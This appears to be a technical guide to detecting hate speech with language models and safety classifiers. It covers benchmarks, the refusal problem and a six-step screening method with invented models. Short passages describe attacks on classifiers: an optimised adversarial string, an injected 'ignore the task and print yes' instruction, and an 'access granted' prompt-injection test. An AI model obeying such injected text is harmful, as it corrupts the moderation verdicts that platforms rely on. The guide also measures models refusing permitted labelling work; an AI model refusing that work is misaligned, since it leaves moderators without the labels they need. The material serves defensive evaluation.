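| Perspective | 99% | 52% | 68% | 0.4% |

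On a smaller set of subtler cases, the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat did best, with an F1 of 89 percent against 78 for OpenAI's tool and 72 for Perspective.

These figures overstate the advantage over the commercial tools, because both tools flagged far fewer harmless exchanges and the researchers used Perspective at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A fair comparison would test the systems at the same false positive rate. The subtler set also included replies that ignored signs of distress, such as hints of self-harm. OpenAI's tool caught 37 percent of these but 84 percent of the biased opinions about people or groups, which are closer to hate speech.

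The harmless exchanges were also easy, because they came from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between crowd workers playing assigned characters. A false positive rate of 2 percent on small talk is weak evidence of how often a model would wrongly flag counterspeech or reclaimed slurs.

Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that the method works best with safety-tuned models, because Llama 2 Chat beat Vicuna and two other instruction-tuned models. But those models differ from Llama 2 Chat in more than safety tuning, and the 70B version of Llama 2 Chat did worse than the two smaller ones despite the same kind of training. Its recall also varied widely with the prompt's wording, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

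The main weakness of this method for hate speech is that its question, "Is it safe to continue?", also covers self-harm, threats and swearing, and doesn't let a platform supply its own definition of hate. If safety tuning has made a model treat counterspeech as unsafe, the method will label that counterspeech toxic.

It also makes jailbreak robustness relevant to detection, which it usually isn't. When the researchers added a string of text optimised against the classifier to each toxic exchange, recall fell by 52 points. An instruction to ignore the task and print "yes" was harmless only because the researchers had put their question after the conversation. With the question first, recall would have fallen by 38 points. Putting the question last is an easy precaution for any labelling prompt.

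### Models built to classify

Purpose-built classifiers now include language models that a developer has retrained to give verdicts instead of conversation. Three families show the range:

| | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | A user's message or a chatbot's reply, with a list of harm categories | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | A text and the policy to check it against | "Yes" or "no", with a probability that the developer can read |
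| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | A text and a policy that the developer wrote | Its reasoning and a label |

Meta made the first Llama Guard by training Llama 2 7B on safety examples sorted into six categories, according to *Opir* (2026). *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images. gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write one before testing the model.

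Refusals are less of a problem with purpose-built classifiers because these models are trained on thousands of hateful texts, each paired with a label as the correct answer. Safety tuning, by contrast, often trains chat models to respond to a slur with an apology.

Purpose-built models can still give the wrong label, and "unsafe" covers more than hate speech. Llama Guard may mark a post unsafe because it mentions a weapon, so a developer who wants hate speech labels has to read the category as well as the verdict. The categories may also define hate speech differently from the platform's rules.

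### OpenAI's multi-policy test

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard with the general models they came from and with gpt-5-thinking, then a leading reasoning model. In the hardest test, each model had to label a text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The other two tests used public datasets and report F1 scores.

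| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can score below 50 percent and still label each policy correctly most of the time. For example, if there were five policies and a model labelled each correctly 86 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 47 percent of the time.

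The most informative comparison is between each safeguard model and its parent, because the two share the same starting point. Training to label text under a written policy added 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller. The 20b safeguard model did about as well as gpt-5-thinking on the multi-policy test, leading by 0.4 points, but trailed it on ToxicChat. That is still impressive for a model small enough to run on one machine. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, none of them covers hate speech alone, and the company has since released much stronger general models.

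OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is slow and costly to run on everything people post. The model's written reasoning can also include rules that are not in the policy, so a moderator shouldn't give it to a user as the official reason for a removal.

OpenAI considers jailbreak robustness less important for the gpt-oss-safeguard models because developers should use them behind the scenes, not as chatbots. Instructions hidden in a post are still a risk. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model output "access granted" against the developer's orders. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for gpt-oss-20b, and the larger safeguard model also did worse than the model it was built from. These were chat tests, but prompt injection in a post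 works in much the same way.

### Newer classifiers

*CoPE* (2025) introduced a 9-billion-parameter classifier that also reads a policy supplied by the developer. On the team's own hate speech set, it reached an F1 of 91 percent, against 87 for GPT-4o. CoPE caught more of the hateful texts (93 percent against 78) but with lower precision (89 percent against 97), so a platform that worries most about wrongful removals could reasonably have chosen GPT-4o. On Ethos, an outside test with a different definition of hate speech, CoPE's F1 fell to 84 percent.

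A larger comparison found no clear winner between classifiers and general models. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers on harmful prompts of many kinds. The best of each type detected 93 to 96 percent of them, with similarly few false flags, but the typical purpose-built system was about five times as fast. On hate speech alone, the spread was enormous:

| System | Type | Hate speech examples flagged |
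|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict setting) | Purpose-built | 85.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Purpose-built | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 64.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Purpose-built | 42.2% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Purpose-built | 3.0% |

The purpose-built systems range from near the top to almost useless, so the type of model predicts very little about performance. GPT-5.2 probably scored lower because it was asked a broad question about harm. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has a middle label for controversial text, which its strict setting counts as unsafe. The harmless prompts in the test were obviously so, which means the results don't show which of these systems over-flag counterspeech.

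Models that read a policy are useful only insofar as they can follow it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of about 20 rules. The model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, did so in 54.0 percent of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3 percent when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions, and 12.9 percent when the policy also used invented concepts that the model could not have seen before.

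None of this was hate speech detection, and naming every broken rule is much harder than giving one yes-or-no answer. The drop between the first two figures is still relevant because real hate speech policies have many exceptions. Meta's general policy, for instance, bans slurs except in some contexts. A short definition with few exceptions is likely to produce more reliable labels than a platform's full rulebook.

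### Seven systems, the same sentences

Classifiers that look reasonable can disagree about the same post. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences: the moderation tools of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and the chat models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Most of the sentences were hateful. Each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and most added a call to exclude or harm the group. The phrases were the same for every group, so any difference in a system's scores between groups came from the group's name.

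Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation tool, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's tool averaged 0.417 and Mistral's 0.943. For sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.588 to 0.970.

The systems disagree less about verdicts than these gaps suggest, because the same score can mean different things in different systems. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence it scored at 0.5. The chat models had no single cut-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing certain slurs, however low they scored it, but flagged sentences about other groups only at higher scores.

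The systems agreed most about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least about education, class and special interests such as animal rights. Fasching and Lelkes treat this as unequal protection. Much of the pattern could instead come from the systems applying different definitions of hate speech, since the prompts deliberately left out a definition to see what each chat model would assume. Nearly every definition covers race, but few cover level of education.

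The positive sentences are harder to explain this way. For sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", with a slur against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to the slur and gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's tool responded to the sentiment and gave 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's tool also gave more than 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. The paper counts Mistral's score as a false positive, but many platforms would want to remove that praise.

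Mistral Large often declined to score sentences containing slurs, so its averages for those groups leave out many of the sentences that mattered most. Fasching and Lelkes report no such problem with Mistral's moderation tool, so it may be the easier choice for text full of slurs.

All seven systems date from 2024 or earlier, and the test sentences are stiffer than what people usually post. The study also had no human judgements to show which system was right, but the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* says the researchers are now collecting them. The study's main lesson is that a platform that changes its classifier also changes the rules it enforces, even if the written policy stays the same. That should still hold for newer models.

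### Cost, definition and accuracy

| Option | Cost and speed | Whose definition | Accuracy on hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned chat model | Slow, and often expensive for the largest models | The developer's, in the prompt | High in the best recent models, if they answer |
| Uncensored chat model | Depends on size; the developer usually has to host it | The developer's, in the prompt | Lower as a group in the one direct comparison |
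| Classifier with fixed categories | Fast and usually cheap | Mostly the model maker's | From very poor to good |
| Classifier that reads a policy | In between; slower if it reasons first | The developer's, in the policy | Close to large chat models in its makers' tests |
| Classifier trained on the platform's own posts | Cheap to run, but needs thousands of labelled posts | Fixed by the labels | Can be the best on posts like those it learned from |

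An uncensored model is the weakest option of the three. It avoids refusals, but so does a policy-reading classifier, which is likely to be more accurate, and so do some safety-tuned chat models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, for example, answered every H-VLI post.

A classifier trained on the platform's own posts is hard to outperform while the rules stay the same, but changing a definition requires new labels and retraining. With a policy-reading model, the developer can edit a paragraph of the policy and rerun the test set the same afternoon.

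The provider of a hosted classifier can shut it down, a risk that the accuracy figures don't measure. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will shut down after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. Platforms and researchers who built thresholds around its scores will have to set them again for a different system. Developers who have downloaded a model can keep running it even if its provider withdraws it.

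Large platforms can combine the options. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner examines. Suppose a small classifier passes on 6 percent of a million daily posts, including 95 percent of the hateful ones, and a large model then correctly labels 90 percent of the hateful posts it receives. The large model reads 60,000 posts instead of a million, and the recall of the whole system is

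*0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5 percent*

The large model can't recover posts that the small model missed, so the small model should have a low threshold for flagging posts. This filtering can also raise the large model's refusal rate, because the small model removes most of the harmless posts and passes on the sensitive ones, which GPT-5, for example, refused far more often.

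## How to screen candidate models

Before comparing how accurately chat models detect hate speech, a developer needs to know whether they will return labels at all. The first four of this screen's six steps check whether a model answers, and only models that answer reliably are then tested on detection.

### Step 1: Fix the definition and the labels

The developer writes down which groups the definition of hate speech protects and how to classify counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and insults aimed at individuals. Two short labels, such as "yes" and "no", work best. A developer who adds a third, such as "unclear", should count how often each model uses it.

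Some posts may not be suitable for automatic classification. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The chat models tested, including GPT-4o, are old, but newer models often can't tell who wrote a post either. Chance and Chang suggest sending such posts to human reviewers.

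The developer also sets the pass marks and the rule for scoring refusals before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to choose whichever rule favours the cheapest model.

### Step 2: Build the test set

The test set needs five types of item, with about 300 of each:

| Type | Invented example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | "Get these disgusting migrants out of our town" | Yes |
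| Implicit hate | "Count your spoons, the Romanians have moved in" | Yes |
| Counterspeech | "Anyone who calls refugees vermin should be ashamed" | No |
| Benign mention of a group | "The Sikh temple is serving free lunch on Sunday" | No |
| Control question | Is this post about transport? "My train was cancelled again" | Yes |

The posts should come from several sources, because a model's behaviour on one collection may not carry over to another. In the rewriting test by Im and colleagues, Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate of nine models on one collection and the highest on another. Accuracy also varies. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts) of 97.6 percent on HateCheck but 77.6 percent on HateXplain, a collection of real posts. A platform's own posts, labelled under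 its own definition, are the best guide to how a model will perform on that platform.

The control questions use the same layout as the rest of the test: a short definition, a post and the same two labels. Only the subject is harmless. They help explain why labels are missing:

| Where labels are missing | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts and counterspeech, but not the control | Safety behaviour | A clearer statement of the task, or another model |
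| All types, including the control | Poor instruction following, or a faulty parser | A stricter answer format, or better code |
| Mostly implicit hate | Uncertainty about what the posts mean | A more detailed definition, or human review |

The control can't prove that safety tuning is responsible, because hateful posts may also contain more slang and misspellings than posts about trains. Screeners can also ask the harmless question about the hateful posts, such as whether a post full of slurs mentions transport. If the model answers that question but refuses to classify the same post for hate speech, the post's wording alone doesn't explain the refusal.

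### How many posts are enough

A model that refuses none of the test posts may still refuse some posts in use. If its true refusal rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent posts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n*

For 300 posts, the limit is 0.99 percent.

| Posts tested, with no refusals | 95% upper limit on the refusal rate |
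|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 300-post test can easily miss a low refusal rate. A model that refuses one post in 200 has a 22 percent chance of refusing none of the 300.

The limit for a single group is much looser than the limit for the whole set. If the 300 explicit posts cover six groups with 50 posts each, a refusal rate of 5 percent against one group could go undetected. Combining all four types of post gives 200 posts per group and a limit of about 1.5 percent. Running 100 posts three times does not count as 300 posts, because a model that answers a post once will probably answer it again.

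GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol returned a valid label for all 12,975 texts that Paschalides and colleagues gave them, so the upper limit for the rate of missing labels on similar texts is about 0.02 percent. Because the models had to answer in a restricted format, this is good evidence that they produce usable output but weaker evidence that they would not have refused if they could answer freely.

### Step 3: Run each model several ways

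The screen should give each model at least three wordings of the question, plus a reversed version of each in which "yes" means the post is acceptable. Running every version three times would take 18 requests per item, or 27,000 for a set of 1,500 items. At the cost per text that Paschalides and colleagues recorded on HateCheck, the full screen would cost about $32 with GPT-6 Sol and $3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. It would cost more with longer posts or with models that write out their reasoning.

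Repeated runs are useful only if the output can vary. Chance and Chang asked each model the same questions three times, and three of the five models that gave explanations repeated them almost word for word. When a model repeats itself like this, the developer learns more by spending money on new posts or wordings than on repeated runs.

The developer should test each candidate model with the same settings as the finished system, including its filters and automatic retries. If that system restricts the model's output to the labels, it can hide refusals, so the developer should also run the test with free text or, if the provider makes token probabilities available, record the total probability the model assigns to the labels.

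### Step 4: Record every kind of failure

The developer saves each raw reply with its stop reason, the model version and the date, then sorts it into one of five categories: valid label, refusal, service-level block, hedge or other failure.

Most replies are easy to sort. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a two-stage method. A keyword search classifies the clear cases, such as a short apology, and a judge model classifies replies that combine refusal language with more than 200 characters of other content. In a labelling test, a reply is valid if it consists of exactly one permitted label, and a judge model or a person can classify the rest.

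The judge model's settings affect the refusal count. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* asked its judge about each reply twice and recorded a refusal if either answer was "yes". This catches more refusals than asking once but creates more false alarms. If a judge mislabeled 2 percent of good replies as refusals each time, independently, this rule would mislabel about 4 percent. A person should therefore check a sample of both the refusals and the replies that the judge accepted.

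The results belong in a table with a row for each target group and a column for each type of post, since an overall rate can hide refusals concentrated on one group.

### Step 5: Measure detection for the models that pass

For the models that pass, the developer calculates recall on explicit and implicit hate, and the false positive rate on counterspeech and benign mentions.

A model can pass and still label poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna answered every HateXplain post and caught 94 percent of the hateful ones, but only 49 percent of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-6 Sol caught 78 percent, and 64 percent of its flags were correct. The task is difficult partly because HateXplain separates hate speech from merely offensive language, and people often disagree about which is which.

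### Step 6: Repeat after every update

A provider can change a model, its filter or its default settings while the developer's code stays the same. The developer should run the screen again after any such change, and after changing the prompt, the parser or the backup model. Reusing the original posts shows which labels have changed. A second, private set of recent posts is a safeguard in case a new model was trained on the original set.

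### Two invented candidates

Suppose a developer screens two models, Alder and Birch, with 300 items of each type. The pass mark is no more than three missing labels for any type. With one wording of the prompt, the models leave these gaps:

| Type | Alder: missing labels | Birch: missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 42 | 24 |
| Implicit hate | 12 | 27 |
| Counterspeech | 30 | 23 |
| Benign mentions | 3 | 25 |
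| Control questions | 0 | 26 |
| Total of 1,500 | 87 (5.8%) | 125 (8.3%) |

Alder has the better total, but the control questions suggest that its problem is harder to fix. It answered all of them but refused many posts containing hateful words, whether or not the writer agreed with them. Birch failed at about the same rate on everything. Its replies are full sentences such as "The post meets the definition", which the developer's code can't read.

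The developer tells Birch to reply with one word, and gives Alder four worked examples and a sentence explaining that a moderation team will use the labels. Both models then label 1,500 new items, because a prompt adjusted to the original posts might work only on those. Alder still leaves 35 explicit posts, 10 implicit posts, 24 pieces of counterspeech and 2 benign mentions without labels. Birch leaves only one explicit post, two implicit posts and one benign mention without labels, and it answers all the control questions. The other wordings, reversed questions and repeated runs give similar results.

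Only Birch goes on to the detection test. The developer has decided in advance that a model must catch at least 90 percent of hateful posts and flag no more than 15 percent of counterspeech. Birch catches 291 of the 300 explicit posts and 255 of the 300 implicit ones, or 91 percent overall. It flags 36 pieces of counterspeech (12 percent) and 6 benign mentions (2 percent).

The developer chooses Birch. The margin of error on the counterspeech figure is nearly 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be slightly over the limit. The developer therefore adds more counterspeech to the next test. Alder might be more accurate on the posts it answers, but it leaves more than one in nine explicit attacks unlabelled.

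### Does the model apply the definition?

A model can score well while ignoring the definition in the prompt if its default labels mostly match the correct ones. To detect this, a developer can ask it to classify the same post under two definitions that require different labels, such as a mild insult against immigrants under HateCheck's definition and Meta's. A model that ignores the definition will give the same label both times, so it will get exactly one of the two right.

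*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) applies this kind of test to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open models. The rules concerned offensive wording, the writer's harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to get away with murder, for instance, shows harmful intent but contains no instructions. When the intent and instruction rules required different labels, the models got both right in only 6 to 17 percent of cases on a collection of messages to chatbots, and in 24 to 53 percent on OpenAI's moderation set.

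These rules are not definitions of hate speech. The correct labels were calculated from GPT-4.1's ratings of each text using fixed formulas. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority vote matched the labels 82 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the rule. The test is good evidence that models can merge two related rules into one judgement of harm. It is unknown how often the newest models do this with two definitions of hate speech, but a developer could find out by testing them on 50 well-chosen posts.

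*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) describes a quicker check. The Caltech researchers asked nine models to explain concepts such as toxicity in their own words, then used text-comparison software to measure how closely each explanation matched a dataset's official definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to label that dataset more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.62) after the researchers removed average differences between datasets. A correlation of this size can help decide which models to test first, but it is too weak to replace testing.

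Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong datasets. The models flagged too few posts under narrow definitions and too many under broad ones. Their average confidence still stayed between 85 and 91 percent, so a developer who had pasted in the wrong definition could not have told from the confidence scores. On one set of news comments, accuracy was 78.4 percent with a hate speech definition written for Twitter and 61.6 percent with a definition of toxic behaviour in games.

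*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), a summary for general readers, recommends trying several plausible definitions before labelling a large collection. If small changes in wording alter many labels, the developer needs a more precise definition or more human checks. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

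### Adjusting the prompt

If a model refuses too often, a developer can legitimately explain the task better by truthfully telling the model what the labels are for and what counts as hate speech. Disguising the post or inventing a purpose is closer to a jailbreak and may cause the model to misjudge the post.

Telling a model that the task is moderation is sensible, but there is little evidence that it works. GPT-5 refused 22 percent of posts with images even though Sun and colleagues told it that it was an expert safety classifier. Stating a purpose can even increase refusals. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a web forum post, describes a small test, run three times, in which four models had to turn 100 harmful queries into safe paraphrases. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed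 the task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave partial or poorer output.

Paraphrasing a harmful request is riskier than labelling a post, and newer models have replaced all four. The models may have treated the phrase as a sign of an attempt to get around their safety training. "For content moderation" might not have the same effect, but a developer should test it alongside other wordings rather than assume it helps.

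Another approach is to forbid refusals. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) studied whether hate speech labels change with the speaker's apparent ethnicity. They told four models to answer only "hateful" or "not hateful" and not to use the phrase "I cannot". The models were 82 to 99 percent accurate, but the researchers did not try the prompt without the ban, so the study can't show that the ban prevented any refusals. Banning one phrase might also lead a model to refuse in different words or to guess.

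In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo changed about 2 percent of its labels when the prompt named the speaker's ethnicity, and 8 to 11 percent when another model had rewritten the post in a dialect. Some rewrites also changed the post's meaning, so the 8 to 11 percent figure probably overstates the effect of dialect. A developer who adds information about the writer should still screen the model again with that information included.

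There is more evidence for definitions and examples, though most of it is about accuracy rather than refusals. Chance and Chang cite 2025 research on antisemitism by Patel and colleagues, in which putting a policy in the prompt was one of the changes that reduced refusals. The average gains in accuracy are small. In the Caltech study, the nine models averaged 80.3 percent with no definition, 82.0 with the correct one, 81.5 with four examples, and 81.6 with both.

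Casanova and colleagues also report that prompting corrected only 34.8 percent of the models' original errors. That figure may understate how much good definitions help, because it includes prompts with deliberately wrong ones. In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers took errors the models had already made and gave the models examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider. Together, these steps corrected 18.7 percent of the errors, and only 8.5 percent of those made with over 90 percent confidence.

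A definition can also make labels worse. Paschalides and colleagues tested CoPE, a classifier that reads a policy, and six set-ups built on structured decision models, which choose from a list of answers. Across four datasets, adding the dataset's own definition significantly improved the results in 8 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 8 and had no clear effect in 12. One small Qwen model changed its labels for 21 percent of the texts in one dataset, with 7 percent going from wrong to right and 14 percent from right to wrong. The comparison did not include GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol. A model whose labels differ from the dataset's may still have applied the definition correctly, because the people who labelled the posts may not have followed it.

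Splitting the definition into separate questions, such as whether a post is abusive and whether it targets a protected group, also did not significantly improve either GPT model on any dataset. It lowered Luna's macro-F1 by as much as 6.4 points.

Chance and Chang found equally mixed results with reclaimed slurs. A more detailed prompt improved the labels of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. The prompt added definitions and also told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the group concerned, so the definitions alone may not explain these changes. Adding a sentence saying that reclaimed language was allowed raised the F1 of Google's ShieldGemma from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model became more lenient towards all posts, including derogatory ones.

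A developer can write more specific rules after reading a model's mistakes. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) automates this by learning decision rules from labelled posts and adding them to the policy in the prompt. Either way, the developer needs fresh posts to test the rules.

### Fine-tuning on labels

If prompting isn't enough, a developer can fine-tune an open model by training it further on correctly labelled posts. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model first decided whether to remove or allow each of 500 tweets, without being given a policy. The study then introduced either a permissive policy, which removed only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, or a strict one, which removed all slurs and offensive language.

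Barreto and colleagues put a policy in the system prompt, and the models changed 48 to 73 percent of the decisions that the researchers counted as conflicting with it. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,500 examples, this share fell in three of the four hate speech tests and rose in the other. They conclude that fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to a new policy.

The paper's figures suggest a better result for Llama under the strict policy. The paper counted as a conflict every tweet the model had originally allowed, including tweets with nothing offensive in them. The percentages imply that 28 of these 127 tweets were hateful or offensive and 99 were neither. The fine-tuned model changed its decision on 22 of the 28 and only 5 of the 99. That is mostly what the policy required, but the paper reports it as a success rate of 21.3 percent (27 of 127). A developer should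 therefore compare a fine-tuned model's labels with the correct ones, not just count the changes.

Fine-tuning can also fit a model too closely to one dataset. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on three collections in turn. Its macro-F1 was 80 to 82 percent on new posts from the same collection, but only 27 percent on HateCheck after training on social media comments. Labeled posts from the platform itself are therefore more useful than a large public collection that defines hate speech differently.

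A few examples may be enough for some tasks. Boudraa, Favre and Urena (2025), in *Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, trained a tiny model to mark the words that show whom a post targets. Its F1 on one collection was 68.2 percent with ten examples and 69.8 percent with the full training set. But a GPT model had produced the labels, and marking words is a different task from deciding whether a post is hateful. None of these studies measured refusals before and after fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model needs to go through the whole screen again.

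### Where refused posts go

A few refusals are acceptable if a person or another system labels those posts. Suppose 3 percent of a platform's posts are explicit hate, 2 percent are implicit hate, 1 percent are counterspeech, 10 percent are benign mentions, and the rest mention no group. With the improved prompt, Alder would leave about 56 of every 10,000 posts unlabeled, about 42 of them hateful. If the platform received a million posts a day, people would have to read about 5,600 of them. At 30 seconds each, that is 47 hours of work a day, which is manageable for a large platform but too much for a volunteer-run forum.

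Asking the same model again may not help. When Casanova and colleagues returned to a sample of posts that Llama-3.1-8B had mislabelled, they had to drop 78.8 percent of them because of refusals. A staged debate reduced but did not eliminate GPT-5's refusals, and it needs several model calls per post.

A second model is usually simpler, but the developer has to test it on the posts that the original model refused. Its refusal rate on an ordinary feed would be misleading, because the refused posts are mostly sensitive and both models may refuse posts that contain the same words. If the second model refused 10 percent of Alder's refused posts, people would have to read about 560 posts each day, compared with 2,800 if it refused half.

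The same arrangement can improve labels as well as replace missing ones. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues took the posts that Laya, a small and fast decision model, was least confident about and sent them to GPT-6 Sol. Macro-F1 improved on all three datasets they tried. Labelling directly with Sol cost about 36 times as much per text as with Jev, the strongest of the decision models on HateCheck, so a platform has good reason to save the larger model for difficult posts.

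A person should review posts that both models refuse, and the system should mark them as unlabelled until then. The test set for the next screen can include these posts with the reviewers' labels, so it will cover more of the posts that models refuse.
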